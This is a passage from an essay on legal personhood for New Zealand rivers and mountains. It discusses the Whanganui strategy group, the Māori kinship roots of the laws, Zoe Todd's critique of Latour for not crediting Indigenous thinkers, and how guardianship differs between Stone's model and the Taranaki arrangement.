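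The closest thing to Latour's assembly is a strategy group of up to seventeen members, set up under a less famous part of the Whanganui Act. Iwi appoint up to six members and local councils up to four. The others represent the conservation department, the fish and game council, Genesis Energy, environmental groups, tourism, recreation, and farming and other primary industries. Genesis, which diverts water from the river, therefore has to sit with people who want that water returned. The members speak for organisations and interests rather than for eels or turbines. They write and review a strategy for the river, which officials must have particular regard to but which is not binding on anyone.

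### Māori thought and Zoe Todd's criticism

The New Zealand laws are not applications of actor-network theory. The claims behind the Whanganui Act are about a century older than the theory, and the Act's central saying is a statement of kinship. Stone had some influence on the legal form of the laws. In 2010 James Morris and the Māori legal scholar Jacinta Ruru drew on his article to suggest that legal personality could express Māori relationships with rivers.

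Zoe Todd, a Métis anthropologist from Canada, has made a wider complaint about who gets the credit for such ideas. In 2013 she heard Latour lecture in Edinburgh about the climate. She waited for him to mention Indigenous thinkers, who had long described climates and animals as active participants in human life, but he did not. She had in mind *Sila*, an Inuit concept that covers weather, breath and the force that animates living things.

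Todd developed the point in a blog post and then in a 2016 article, "An Indigenous Feminist's Take on the Ontological Turn". She argues that European scholars win praise for discovering that the world is more than passive matter, while universities neglect the Indigenous people who had already said so. When scholars do use Indigenous ideas, they often take them from European anthropologists and separate them from Indigenous law and continuing struggles over land. She sees this as part of colonialism, because it affects whom universities cite, invite and hire.

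Latour's defenders can answer Todd only in part. He did not copy the theory from Indigenous sources, since its vocabulary came from the study of laboratories and stories. He also acknowledged in *Politics of Nature* that other peoples had never divided the world into nature and society, and he relied on anthropologists who had lived with them. But Todd's charge is about credit, and these peoples mostly appear in Latour's account as examples that anthropologists report, while scientists and philosophers appear by name as people with arguments. Latour held that an assembly should hear from those who know a thing well, and by that standard he could have cited Indigenous thinkers directly.

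The difference also affects how a representative should behave. Stone modelled his guardian on someone who looks after a person no longer able to manage alone, so the stream is the dependent party. At Taranaki, the mountain is the ancestor and the people are its descendants, who owe it care and depend on it for their identity and water. Any competent lawyer could be Stone's guardian, but an ancestor's representative also needs the descendants' trust, which is one reason the iwi choose half the board.
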